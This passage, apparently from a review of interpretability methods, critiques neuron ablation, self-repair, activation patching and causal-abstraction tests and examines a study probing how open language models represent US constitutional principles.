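| Gemma 3 12B | 28.5 / 0.4 / 51.6 | 47.3 / 7.2 / 62.6 | 39.8 / 1.2 / 7.4 |
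| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.4 / 0.1 / 6.5 | 11.8 / 1.4 / 37.4 | 18.2 / 1.4 / 14.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 6.2 / 0.0 / 18.3 | 20.0 / 15.0 / 46.6 | 20.8 / 0.0 / 13.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 13.4 / 0.5 / 37.4 | 48.8 / 4.2 / 60.8 | 18.2 / 0.0 / 18.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0 / 0.0 / 46.4 | 53.4 / 0.0 / 64.4 | 35.0 / 0.0 / 9.8 |

Onami and colleagues conclude that the top neurons strongly influence legal reasoning, while random ones make almost no difference. But the collapse in the middle figures probably happened because the models stopped giving answers that the scoring program could read, not because they lost their legal reasoning. A model that forgot all its law but still picked an option would be right about as often as someone guessing. The scores on PIQA are the clearest evidence. Its questions have two options, so guessing gives 50%, yet five of the seven models scored below 2% after suppression and a sixth scored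 2.3%. To score that low while still choosing options, a model would have to recognise the right answer and avoid it, which is much less likely than giving unreadable answers. On translation, six of the models scored 0.3% or less after suppression, which also suggests that they had stopped producing usable text.

The unedited models seem to have had trouble with the format too. Gemma 4 scored 0.8% on PIQA and GPT-OSS scored 11.2%. Zeroing random neurons changed accuracy by more than 10 points in 12 of the 21 legal comparisons, and in 10 of those accuracy rose. Llama, for example, went from 25.0% to 46.4% on LexEval. Zeroing thousands of random neurons is unlikely to have made Llama better at Chinese law, but it could easily have changed how the model laid out its answers. Reporting the share of valid answers, and the accuracy among those, would have separated the two effects, as would comparing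 the probabilities the model gives to the option letters.

Earlier work supports the same explanation. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2024), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, used a similar score on multiple-choice questions with Llama 2 7B. Some high-scoring neurons promoted option letters such as "A" and "B", or words like "and" and "the". When Chen and colleagues excluded these, suppressing the remaining high-scoring neurons affected the intended school subject 5.6 times as much as unrelated ones, up from 1.8 times.

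Onami and colleagues looked for neurons common to all seven tasks. The number that ranked in the top 0.5% for every task ranged from none in GPT-OSS to 2,055 of 5,570 in Llama. However, this filter would miss neurons for option letters, because the mathematics and translation tasks don't require one. Such neurons could rank high in all five multiple-choice tasks and still count as specific to each.

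The comparisons between tasks are more convincing. In the two Gemma models and GPT-OSS, zeroing one task's top neurons mostly left performance on the other tasks unchanged. In the Qwen models, it reduced performance on nearly every task to close to zero, but when the shared neurons were excluded, the drop was largely confined to the task used to select the neurons. Another task's top neurons are a stricter control than random ones, since they also have high scores. The results therefore support the claim that different neurons matter for performance on different benchmarks. They don't show that this is because of the benchmarks' legal content, since the benchmarks also differ in language, length and format. Onami and colleagues also chose the 0.5% cut-off because the task-specific pattern was clearest there. At 1%, performance fell to nearly zero on all tasks.

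The evidence for neurons common to legal tasks is weaker. In five models, the legal benchmarks shared relatively many top neurons, and in three of them, zeroing the neurons for one legal benchmark tended weakly to lower accuracy on the others. But in four models, the legal neurons also overlapped substantially with those for MedQA and PIQA, which would be expected if many of them handled the multiple-choice format. In GPT-OSS, the legal neurons overlapped with those for mathematics and medicine, which format alone doesn't explain. Onami and colleagues interpret these overlaps as a sign of neurons important for general reasoning.

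Even a set of neurons specific to legal tasks would not be a representation of a legal principle. The score averages over a whole benchmark, so a neuron can rank high by helping equally with speech, contracts and theft, even if its activation is the same whether or not free expression governs the case. To study the principle, a researcher would have to compare questions that share a format but differ in whether free expression governs them.

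### Self-repair

Ablation can also have too little effect, because later layers can compensate for what was removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a named player plays. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer raised or lowered the score of the word the model had originally favoured. A later attention layer often began to contribute more, and some late feed-forward layers, which normally lowered that word's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored most of what the ablation had removed. This compensation is called self-repair, and McGrath and colleagues warn that a weak ablation effect does not show that a component is unimportant.

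Ablation can make a component look unimportant when other components compensate for its loss. For example, after "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, prefers "Mary" to "John" by a margin of 2.57. Three attention heads (separate units within attention layers) help write the name into the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

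Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component in every test that examines components singly in the intact model. Removing either has no effect, just as removing one of the two signals has no effect in the "or" arrangement. They therefore remove the main components first, then measure how much more effect removing each remaining component has than before. This ranked the known backup heads above other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the method was identifying backups for the main heads specifically.

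Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair on ordinary text, not just on a few well-known prompts, when they removed single attention heads in several families of models. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Perhaps 30% of it came from the rescaling step, without other components having to compensate. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, and dividing by the shorter length amplifies everything that remains. The replacement value matters here too. On the words where one head contributed most, zeroing it always caused this amplification, while resampling it did so for about 91% of words.

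Researchers dispute whether the rest of the compensation comes from components "taking over". Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components were already opposing the removed signal in the unedited model. Suppose one neuron adds 4 to the score for the right answer, and a later neuron that reads its signal subtracts 1. Removing the signal eliminates both contributions, so the total falls by only 3. The ablation therefore understates the first neuron's contribution, even though nothing has switched on. Ahmad and colleagues gradually varied the signal in four models that judged statements true or false, and tracked 81 later components. The contributions of 68 changed reliably and roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of those 68 opposed it.

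Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a similar opposition in ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has just written. But release of opposition may be only part of the explanation. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), removing ten attention heads one at a time from a small model reduced the opposition almost to zero, while the contribution of backup heads grew. The main experiments of Ahmad and colleagues also covered only the true/false task, at a single answer token. In a further test on GPT-2's choice between names, seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the straight-line pattern, and all seven opposed the signal.

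Either mechanism makes a null result weak evidence that the model doesn't use the representation. If projecting out the free-expression direction leaves the clerk's opinion unchanged, a backup may have supplied the same information, or the loss of an opposing signal may have offset the damage. The experimenter may also have edited the wrong tokens or removed a direction, taken from a probe's weights, that later layers don't use. To narrow this down, she can train a new probe on later layers after the removal. If that probe still identifies free-expression cases, the information survived or the model rebuilt it, and she can remove those later copies too and check whether the opinion changes. As a positive control, she can apply the same procedure to a representation that the model is known to need, which should visibly change what it writes.

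## Activation patching: exchanging internal states

The result of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the removed signal. Activation patching takes this value from another run of the model, usually on a closely matched input. The edit can then change one feature that differs between the two cases and leave what they share intact.

### A patching run on two matched cases

The speech case is the earlier example, in which the city dismissed a clerk for his post about the mayor. The attendance case uses the same words, except that the city dismissed the clerk for missing shifts. Both prompts end with "The main issue is the clerk's". The experimenter takes the model's score for "speech" as the next word and subtracts its score for "attendance". These scores, called logits, are the numbers that the model converts into probabilities. If the difference is 3 in the speech case and −2 in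 the attendance case, the natural contrast between the cases is 5.

She runs the model on the speech case and saves its activations, then runs it on the attendance case without edits. She then runs the attendance case again, replacing the activation at one layer and token with the saved one from the speech case and letting the later layers run on the result. If the score difference rises from −2 to 1, the swap has transferred 3 of the 5 points in the natural contrast, or 0.6 of it.

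She can also copy in the other direction, from the attendance case into the speech case, and measure how much of the contrast disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda call copying into the case that lacks the behaviour "denoising" and the reverse "noising", and stress that the two are not symmetric. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the method for non-experts, concludes too quickly from an unchanged output that the model encoded the relevant information elsewhere. In the "and" arrangement, copying in only one signal also leaves the output unchanged.

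A successful swap also does not show where the model computed the information. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Copying the neuron's value into a run on a different prompt is enough to restore "Prize", because that value already reflects the information the head copied. In the extreme case, copying the last token's activation after the final layer transfers the entire difference in output in any model, because the prediction of the next word depends only on that activation.

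### Choosing the cases, the place and the measure

The most important choice in activation patching is how to create the matched input. Some researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, and others replace those tokens with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. When the feed-forward layers were patched, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

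Noise may exaggerate effects because it disrupts the model's computation as well as removing information. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, the attention heads that write the name into the output normally put 58% of their attention on the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda exchanged the names, the heads' attention followed the exchange. When they added noise instead, the heads put 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the earlier heads that guide them recovered all of the score difference after an exchange, but only about half of it after noise. This favours testing legal reasoning with a second realistic case rather than a scrambled version of the first.

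Two realistic pairs can still trace different information, depending on which detail they vary. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second mention of "John", patching detected just one of the three main name-writing heads. When they changed the names in the first clause, almost every version of the method found all three. A legal pair that varies the city's motive will show where the model represents why the clerk lost his job. An experimenter needs another pair to find where it represents that conduct conveyed a message, such as a bus driver turning her back on the mayor in protest or to find her coat. Free expression depends on both facts, so the experiment needs both kinds of pair.

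The tokens also have to line up between the two prompts. "For his post about the mayor, not for his missed shifts" contains the same words as its reversal, but in a different order, so the tokens don't match position by position. The tokens of the instruction that follows do line up, and information about the facts has to pass through them to reach the opinion.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the whole residual stream and then narrowing down to attention heads, neurons or SAE features. Path patching sends the copied value to only one later component, which helps to distinguish a signal that affects the output directly from one that works through another component. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, patching 3, 5 or 10 adjacent feed-forward layers together gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the layers' separate effects, so the result of patching several layers should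 be attributed to the whole group rather than to its middle layer.

Both papers prefer the difference between two scores as the output measure. Probabilities distort the comparison, because a component that adds 2 to a word's score can raise the word's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They can also hide components that work against the answer. In one experiment the correct name had a probability of only 0.03 before patching, so no component could lower it by more than 0.03, and Zhang and Nanda missed one of two heads known to oppose the correct name. The score difference can also mislead, because a patch that merely damages the model may lower the score for "attendance" and so appear to favour "speech", so the experimenter should look at both scores separately.

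A full opinion has no single next word to score, so researchers have to classify it, and the method they use can also change the result. When Che and Li repeated the steering experiment on unknown names, a language model classified 79.0% of the steered answers as declining to give a substantive answer. The original study's method, which searches for set phrases, classified 92.3% of the same answers that way.

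### Testing a hypothesised variable

Swapping an activation shows that it matters for the difference between two cases, but not what it represents. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) provides a general theory for testing interpretations of activations, which also covers steering and the removal of concepts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the idea in terms of two causal models. The low-level model is the network itself, and the high-level model is the researcher's hypothesis about what the network computes. The hypothesis is a good abstraction if changing a variable in it has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

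The usual test is an interchange intervention. The researcher gives a variable in the hypothesis the value it has for another input and works out what the output should become. She then replaces the matching activation in the network with the one the other input produces, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. According to *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), an early application of the theory to neural networks focused on these interventions.

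Suppose a direction might represent either the principle of free expression or speech vocabulary, and that whatever it represents decides whether the opinion discusses free expression. Copying its value from other cases into the fence dispute, which has neither, gives these predictions:

| Source of the copied value | If the direction represents the principle | If it represents vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
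| The clerk's post about the mayor | Free expression | Free expression |
| The bus driver who turned her back | Free expression | No change |
| The late anthology of speeches | No change | Free expression |

Both hypotheses predict the same result in the clerk's case, so a researcher who used only cases like it would find that both fit perfectly. The other two cases are needed to distinguish them. A hypothesis with more variables makes more predictions. For example, if the opinion requires both that the conduct conveyed a message and that the employer acted because of it, copying in the first should change the opinion only in cases where the second is already present.

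No hypothesis this simple will predict the result of every swap in a large model. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* notes, researchers in practice aim for approximate abstraction. They can report how often the prediction was correct, for example in 86 of 100 swaps. They should include enough swaps for which rival hypotheses predict different outputs, because if the output rarely changes, even the hypothesis that the activation does nothing will usually predict correctly.

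### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li turned these swaps into measures of sufficiency and use. Let $c_1$ be an input on which the model shows the behaviour and $c_0$ its match. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_0$ be the feature's values on them, and $Y(c,z)$ the behaviour on input $c$ when the experimenter sets the feature to $z$. The natural contrast is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\left[Y(c_1,Z_1)-Y(c_0,Z_0)\right],$$

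where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. Installation copies the value into the input without the behaviour, and removal does the reverse:

$$\rho_{\text{install}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[Y(c_0,Z_1)-Y(c_0,Z_0)\right]}{\Delta},\qquad \rho_{\text{remove}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[Y(c_1,Z_1)-Y(c_1,Z_0)\right]}{\Delta}.$$

Both are 1 if the feature accounts for the whole contrast and 0 if it accounts for none. Che and Li use installation to measure sufficiency.

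They add another test of use, called downstream rescue. The experimenter makes an edit early in the model that changes both the feature and the behaviour. She leaves this edit in place, restores only the feature to its natural value at a later layer, and measures how much of the behaviour returns:

$$\rho_{\text{rescue}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[Y_{U+R}-Y_U\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[Y(c_1,Z_1)-Y_U\right]}.$$

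Here $Y_U$ is the behaviour under the early edit alone and $Y_{U+R}$ the behaviour after the restoration. If the early edit lowers the behaviour in the speech case from 3 to −1, and restoring the free-expression direction raises it to 2, rescue is 3/4. Rescue can reveal a feature that removal misses. In the "or" arrangement, removing one signal changes nothing, but after an early edit has disabled both, restoring one brings the behaviour back. Che and Li therefore measure use by the larger of removal and rescue.

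### From 46 points of steering to 1.5

Che and Li's audit mainly examined the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier researchers had selected this feature for how well its activity separated unknown names from known ones, and only then steered with it. The behaviour studied was abstention on questions of the form "Who directed the movie *12 Angry Men*?" Steering on the tokens from the name to the end of the prompt raised abstention from 33% to 79%.

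Che and Li then took 400 new questions about unknown names and set the feature to a chosen value only at the last token of the name. Without edits, the feature's median value was 4.8 and its highest was 31.7. Raising it to 15.5, near the top of its natural range, increased abstention from 37.0% to 38.5% (95% interval for the change: −1.2 to 4.2 percentage points). Raising it to 117.8, the value that the published steering reaches, increased abstention by 12 points.

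The 46-point effect came from editing many more tokens, so the fair comparison is between 1.5 and 12 points. That gap could arise if the effect simply grew in proportion to the push. The large push moved the feature about 10.5 times as far from its median as the small one, so 12 points at the high value would predict about 1.1 at the natural one. The gap therefore doesn't require Che and Li's explanation that large pushes may engage parts of the model that natural values do not. Under either explanation, the feature's natural variation is too small to explain much of the model's abstention.

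The companion feature for known names did no better. Che and Li asked 500 questions using either a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", or a rare one, such as "BFP4F". The common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole residual stream at the name from the common version into the rare one raised accuracy by 10.6 points, so nearly all of the information behind the advantage was available at that position. Copying only the feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

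The full set of swaps gave these results, as fractions of the natural contrast:

| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 grammatical features, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

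The single features in the first two rows may still have an effect. Che and Li had 148 matched pairs for Gemma, and the interval for installing the unknown-entity feature runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the feature could naturally account for none of the contrast or as much as a third of it.

The directions are differences of means between known and unknown names, and the asymmetries in their effects are too large to be chance. Without edits, Llama abstained 120 times out of 400 for known names and 299 times for unknown ones. Installing the direction raised abstention for known names to 280, but removing it lowered abstention for unknown names only to 287. Redundancy would explain this asymmetry, but redundancy alone would also predict that restoring the direction after the early edit would bring back most of the lost abstention. The early edit reduced abstention from 299 to 249, and restoring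 the direction raised it only to 262. Later layers may have compensated for the edits, as in self-repair, or the early edit may have damaged something that the direction cannot replace.

In Gemma, the direction appears necessary for much of the behaviour but far from sufficient. Without edits, the model abstained 45 times out of 148 for known names and 86 for unknown ones. Removing the direction lowered the 86 to 61, but installing it raised the 45 only to 56. The early edit lowered the 86 to 64, and restoring the direction recovered only 2 of the 22 lost abstentions, so most of that edit's effect must have reached the output by other routes.

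All of these tests edited one token at one layer, which can make a representation look less important than it is. Che and Li show this with a direction for refusing instructions. Setting it to its average value for refusals raised refusals by 29 points, so the method can detect effects of values within the direction's natural range. Removing the direction at one layer and token lowered refusals by only 5 or 6 points, but removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. Removing a free-expression direction at one word of the prompt could likewise have little effect because the model also represents the principle at many other words.

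The grammatical features show what a strong result looks like. Other researchers had found that these features help Pythia-70M, a very small open model, choose between "The nurse is" and "The nurses are". The original test sentences reused nouns from the training set, so Che and Li built 232 pairs with new nouns. Their measure was the singular verb's score minus the plural verb's score, which differed by 7.32 between singular and plural subjects. Installing the features accounted for about 95% of this difference, and so did removing them. In a related test that used average values instead of matched ones, random sets of the same number of similarly active features shifted the measure by at most 0.65.

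These results are not directly comparable with those for the name features, because they involve 147 features instead of one, and Che and Li edited them after the last of the model's six layers, at the token from which it predicts the verb. Features read after the final layer may simply encode a preference for "is" over "are", which would also produce high scores for installation and removal. The rescue result is more informative, but it concerns a smaller effect, since the early edit reduced the score by only 1.21. A legal test that made its edits just before the output would have the same problem, because copying in a preference for the word "speech" would reproduce the contrast without showing how the model reached it.

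### Writing a value into the model

There are several ways to install a value. For a direction, the experimenter can set how far the activation extends along it and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. An SAE feature is harder to set because the encoder reads its value with one vector and the decoder writes it with another. For the unknown-entity feature, adding 1 unit of the decoder direction raises the encoder's reading by only about 0.28, so Che and Li had to add about 35 units to raise the reading by 10.

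With many features at once, writing one also disturbs the readings of others. Che and Li compared two solutions for the grammatical features. The decoder update adds the requested changes along the decoder directions:

$$h'=h+(a_S^{*}-a_S)\,W_{\text{dec},S}.$$

Here $S$ is the chosen set of features, $a_S$ their current values and $a_S^{*}$ the requested ones. When the edited activation is passed through the encoder, the resulting feature values differ somewhat from the requested ones. The encoder-constrained update instead searches for a change to the activation that makes the encoder output almost exactly the requested values.

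The more exact edit reproduced the behaviour less well than the decoder update. Installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56, while removal stayed about the same, at 0.95 and 0.98. Che and Li attribute this to later layers reading the residual stream rather than the SAE's encoder, so an edit can be accurate by the encoder's standard without being accurate for the model. With either update, the model preferred the right verb in about 99% of the pairs. The difference appeared only in the size of that preference, where the average error was 0.60 for the decoder update and 1.48 for the more exact one. A claim that a feature is sufficient for a free-expression opinion is therefore incomplete without a description of how the experimenter set the feature's value.

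### The subspace illusion

Even when the patched values come from the model's own runs, an edit may not work through the computation the model normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a direction can make a model behave as if a feature had changed by activating a dormant pathway, which plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour.

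A two-number activation shows how. Let $x_1$ be 1 in the speech case and −1 in the attendance case, and let the later layers ignore it. Let $x_2$ be 0 in both cases, although the later layers would respond to it if it changed. The model gets its information about the case from another token, through a signal $c$ that is also 1 or −1. The preference for a free-expression opinion is

$$F=c+2x_2.$$

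Now the experimenter patches along the direction (1, 1), copying how far the activation extends along it from one case to the other.

| Run | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech case, unedited | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attendance case, unedited | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Attendance case, direction patched | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Speech case, direction patched | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Attendance case, both numbers copied | 1 | 0 | −1 |

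Installation and removal both score a perfect 1, and every value copied along the direction is natural. Yet $x_1$ has no effect on the output, and $x_2$ never varies in ordinary runs. The patch works because the direction mixes the two, so a difference in $x_1$ changes $x_2$. The last row shows that the perfect scores are misleading, because copying the whole activation changes nothing, which would be strange if this activation carried the information. An experimenter who patches a free-expression direction should therefore always patch the full activation at the same place as well.

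The result also depends on the choice of direction. In this example, patching along (1, 1) has the largest effect of any direction, so a search for the most effective patch would select it. The difference of means is (1, 0), and patching along it has no effect, which is the correct result.

Che and Li reply that this illusion is less of a threat to their tests. It arises in the inner layer of a feed-forward network, where it relies on directions that the network's output matrix maps to zero. Such directions must exist because the inner layer usually has several times as many entries as the residual stream it writes to. Che and Li edited the residual stream, where there need not be any direction without effect. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

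This lowers the risk but does not remove it. Shafran and Geva found that the output responds mainly to about 1% of the directions in the residual stream, and many of the others barely affect it. Che and Li acknowledge that combining a natural value for one feature with the rest of another input's activation can produce a state that no real input would. Makelov and colleagues ask for further evidence that the patched direction is the one the model uses, though they do not reject this kind of patching.

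### Patching between training stages

The copied activation can also come from another version of the same model. The prompt stays the same, and the swap shows at which token positions and layers further training changed the computation. Laubrock used this method to study why base models judged negated statements badly even though probes could read the right answer from their activations.

The statements had the form "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Laubrock used $d'$ to measure how well the models' preferences between "True" and "False" separated true statements from false ones. A score of 0 is chance, and a negative score means that the model tends to favour "True" more for false statements than for true ones. As base models, OLMo 2 scored 0.80 and Apertus scored −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example dialogues, OLMo 2 scored 3.36 and Apertus scored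 4.54, the highest possible value. Probes had already scored 4.54 on both base models.

The base models apparently lacked a connection between the answer and the negation. Laubrock trained another probe on simple statements without "not" and applied it to the negated ones. In the base models, the probe got them backwards, scoring −1.28 and −1.43, as it would if its direction encoded only whether the city and the country belong together. After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe scored 0.69 and 3.05.

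To locate the change, Laubrock ran one version on each prompt, saved its residual stream, and copied parts of it into the other version. At layer 16 of 32, on 300 pairs of statements, the results were:

| Run | OLMo 2 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, unedited | 0.63 | −0.87 |
| Fine-tuned model, unedited | 3.20 | 4.15 |
| Base model, fine-tuned states at the statement | 1.51 | no effect |
| Base model, fine-tuned states after the statement | 3.26 | 4.15 |
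| Fine-tuned model, base states after the statement | 1.07 | −1.09 |

The tokens after the statement contain only an instruction to answer with one word and the cue "Answer:". Replacing the activations at these tokens repaired the base models completely, and the reverse swap undid most or all of the repair. This supports Laubrock's conclusion that further training can change how a model reads out information it already represents.

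Patching at 12 different layers complicates that conclusion. In OLMo 2, patching the fine-tuned states of the statement itself into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the repair. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement, and the base model's later layers could use the new encoding. In the other models, the statement's states transferred at most 45% of the repair in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. By the middle layers, the tokens after the statement carried the repair in most of these models. Because those tokens had already taken in information from the statement, patching shows where the difference is at a given layer but not which computation produced it.

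When models were asked whether a human or an AI wrote a text, training had the opposite effect, lowering $d'$ by 0.34 on average across six model families. For textbook summaries in Apertus, $d'$ fell from 0.43 to −0.04 during fine-tuning. Giving the fine-tuned model the base model's layer-16 states at the question restored $d'$ to 0.41, whereas swapping the states at the text had almost no effect. The reverse swap at the question lowered the base model's $d'$ to −0.42, well below that of the fine-tuned model. A model with swapped states can therefore behave unlike either original model, which limits how precisely we can interpret the share of a change that a swap transfers. In the lower layers of Apertus, the text's states also carried part of the change.

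Laubrock then tested directly whether training data can alter the readout by training five versions of the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations while varying the additional data. One version was also trained on 1,994 news texts correctly labeled as written by a human or an AI. It scored 4.28 on new news texts, compared with −0.30 for the version without additions. On short chat messages it scored −0.58, worse than chance, although a probe could still identify their authorship as well as before. Its answers on the chats followed the scores of a probe for authorship in news, with a rank correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.04 for the version trained on random labels. The model had learned to answer from a signal that the base model already represented, and it kept using that signal on texts where it was misleading.

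A legal version of the experiment would run the clerk's case through a base model and its instruction-tuned version, then exchange states between them at the facts and, in a separate test, at the instruction to write an opinion. If, at every layer, only the states at the instruction transferred the difference between the models' opinions, instruction tuning would probably have changed how the model uses the facts rather than how it encodes them. Without such a test, results from base models, including those from patching Supreme Court cases, don't show how an instruction-tuned model uses the same representation.

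## Five constitutional principles in open models: one study in full

A small 2026 study used one set of legal cases to probe, patch and steer base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Its author concludes that instruction-tuned models represent constitutional principles, that most base models don't, and that the representations shape the opinions models write, sometimes unpredictably. The evidence for the first conclusion is fairly good if "represent" means only that a probe can predict which principles a case involves. The evidence for the other two is much weaker, mainly because the study lacks comparisons that would rule out other explanations.

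### The cases, the scores and the prompt

The cases are 49 landmark decisions of the US Supreme Court, such as *Roe v. Wade* on abortion and *Brown v. Board of Education* on segregated schools. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, helped select them. It then read each majority opinion and scored from 0 to 1 how much each of five principles drove the result: free expression, equal protection, due process (fair and lawful treatment by the government), federalism (the division of power between the national and state governments), and privacy or liberty. A second Claude model reviewed the scores, and the author spot-checked them by hand.

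The tested models came from several families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and had 3 to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt gave the facts of a case and the legal question, followed by a note naming the five principles. It ended with a question about how the court should rule and which principles should guide the decision.

The scores describe the Court's opinion, but the tested models saw only the facts, and the same facts can support a ruling on several grounds. A court might strike down a ban on a protest march because it restricts the marchers' speech, or because its wording is too vague to obey, which violates due process. A probe can't predict the scores in such cases without information about how the Court reasoned.

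A model may have memorised that information. Anyone who recognises a pregnant woman's challenge to a Texas abortion law can recall the ground of *Roe* without analysing the facts. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found that models' political leanings on 32 Supreme Court cases strongly reflected those of the training text. Invented cases avoid the problem of recall. For example, *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* used 92 synthetic criminal cases with ambiguous evidence. But generated cases can contain stock phrases, as Zhang and Ashley's passages did.

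The scores are also uncertain because one developer's models helped choose the cases, scored them and reviewed the scores. If Claude tends to treat any mention of the press in an opinion as a sign of free expression, the review could easily miss this bias. Lawyers could independently score a sample, and reporting how often they agreed with Claude would show how much this matters.

Every prompt includes the same note naming the principles, so the note alone can't help a probe tell cases apart. But it turns an open legal question into a choice from a list, and a probe at the last token could be detecting the choice a tuned model has already made.

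### What the probes found

The author recorded each model's activations at the last prompt token at every layer and fitted ridge regressions to predict the five scores from them, measuring $R^2$ by five-fold cross-validation. Instruction-tuned models generally had higher $R^2$ than their base versions, especially in later layers. The largest gains were in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 27B. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the base version had the higher $R^2$.

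Permutation tests gave the same picture. For every tuned family except Qwen 2.5 32B, probes fitted to the real scores outperformed those fitted to shuffled scores more than 99% of the time. Base models didn't consistently outperform their shuffled versions in any family. (The study's own summary makes an exception for Qwen's base models, which these tests don't clearly support.)

So the tuned models' activations very probably contain something that tracks the scores. The study reports no classifier trained on the words alone, so the activations could still be tracking vocabulary. The author argues that the representations go deeper than keywords because they are clearest in later layers, but a concept that is clearest in later layers isn't necessarily abstract.

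It would be strange if a base model's activations contained nothing that distinguished a case about a censored newspaper from one about a state tax, since the facts of the two cases share few words. More likely, the probe missed the information, either because 49 cases were too few or because the information was stronger at other tokens. Token position could matter because a tuned model at the end of this prompt is about to give a ruling, whereas a base model may be about to continue with another exam question. Running a word-count classifier on the same 49 cases would help test this. If it outperformed its shuffled versions, that would show the information was in the prompt and that the base probes failed because of the measurement method.

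To show that tuning made a difference, the study would also need to test the difference between the two models directly. Suppose the tuned model's probe scores higher than 99% of its shuffled versions and the base model's probe scores higher than 90%. Only the first result passes the usual threshold, but the difference between the two could easily be noise. One way to test it would be to repeatedly resample the 49 cases and recalculate both values of $R^2$.

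### Whether tuning creates the representation

*Decoded but Unused* (2026), a study of moral judgements, made a similar comparison and found the concept in both the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B. It used sympathetic and condemning accounts written for each of 100 dilemmas from two works of fiction. A probe at the last token told the two kinds of account apart with 92% accuracy in the base model and 97% in the tuned model. But switching from the condemning to the sympathetic account raised the preference for "Yes" over "No" by an average of 12.18 logits in the tuned model and only 0.04 in the base model.

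The experimenters also found ten attention heads in the tuned model that pushed its answer toward the account. Replacing the outputs of these heads with averages reduced the shift from 12.18 to 5.04, while doing the same to ten random heads left it at about 12.4. The legal study has no equivalent control.

A sympathetic tone is easier to detect from wording than the legal ground of a decision, so the 92% doesn't measure how well base models represent free expression. It does show that a last-token probe can succeed on a base model whose answers don't reflect the concept. The probe's position alone therefore doesn't fully explain the legal study's result, and the small number of cases may matter more.

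Other comparisons suggest that the answer depends on the concept. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the direction for truthfulness was very similar in base and further-trained models and could be used to intervene in both, while the direction for refusal differed. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) compared attention heads on pairs of moral sentences. In Llama 3.2 3B, one of the two models in which the legal probes improved most, tuning reduced the heads' total effect by 33% but barely changed how that effect was divided among them. Tuning can therefore make a signal much weaker or stronger without giving the model a new mechanism.

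Neuronpedia has a constitutional-rights feature from layer 22 of what appears to be the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which is a little direct evidence that a base model represents constitutional vocabulary. Even if the feature tracks only words, that would be more than the legal study's probes of base models reliably found.

### Tracing the signal to attention heads

The author next asked which parts of Gemma 2 27B produce the signal. The residual stream is the sum of the contributions $c_j$ from each component $j$, so the score of a probe with direction $w$ is $\sum_j w\cdot c_j$ plus a constant. The author calculated each component's share, $w\cdot c_j$, for every case and correlated it with Claude's scores.

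Eight of the ten most influential components were attention components. The attention heads at layer 22 had a mean absolute correlation of 0.882 across the five principles. Individual heads had lower correlations than the layers they belonged to, so the author infers that many heads identify a principle jointly.

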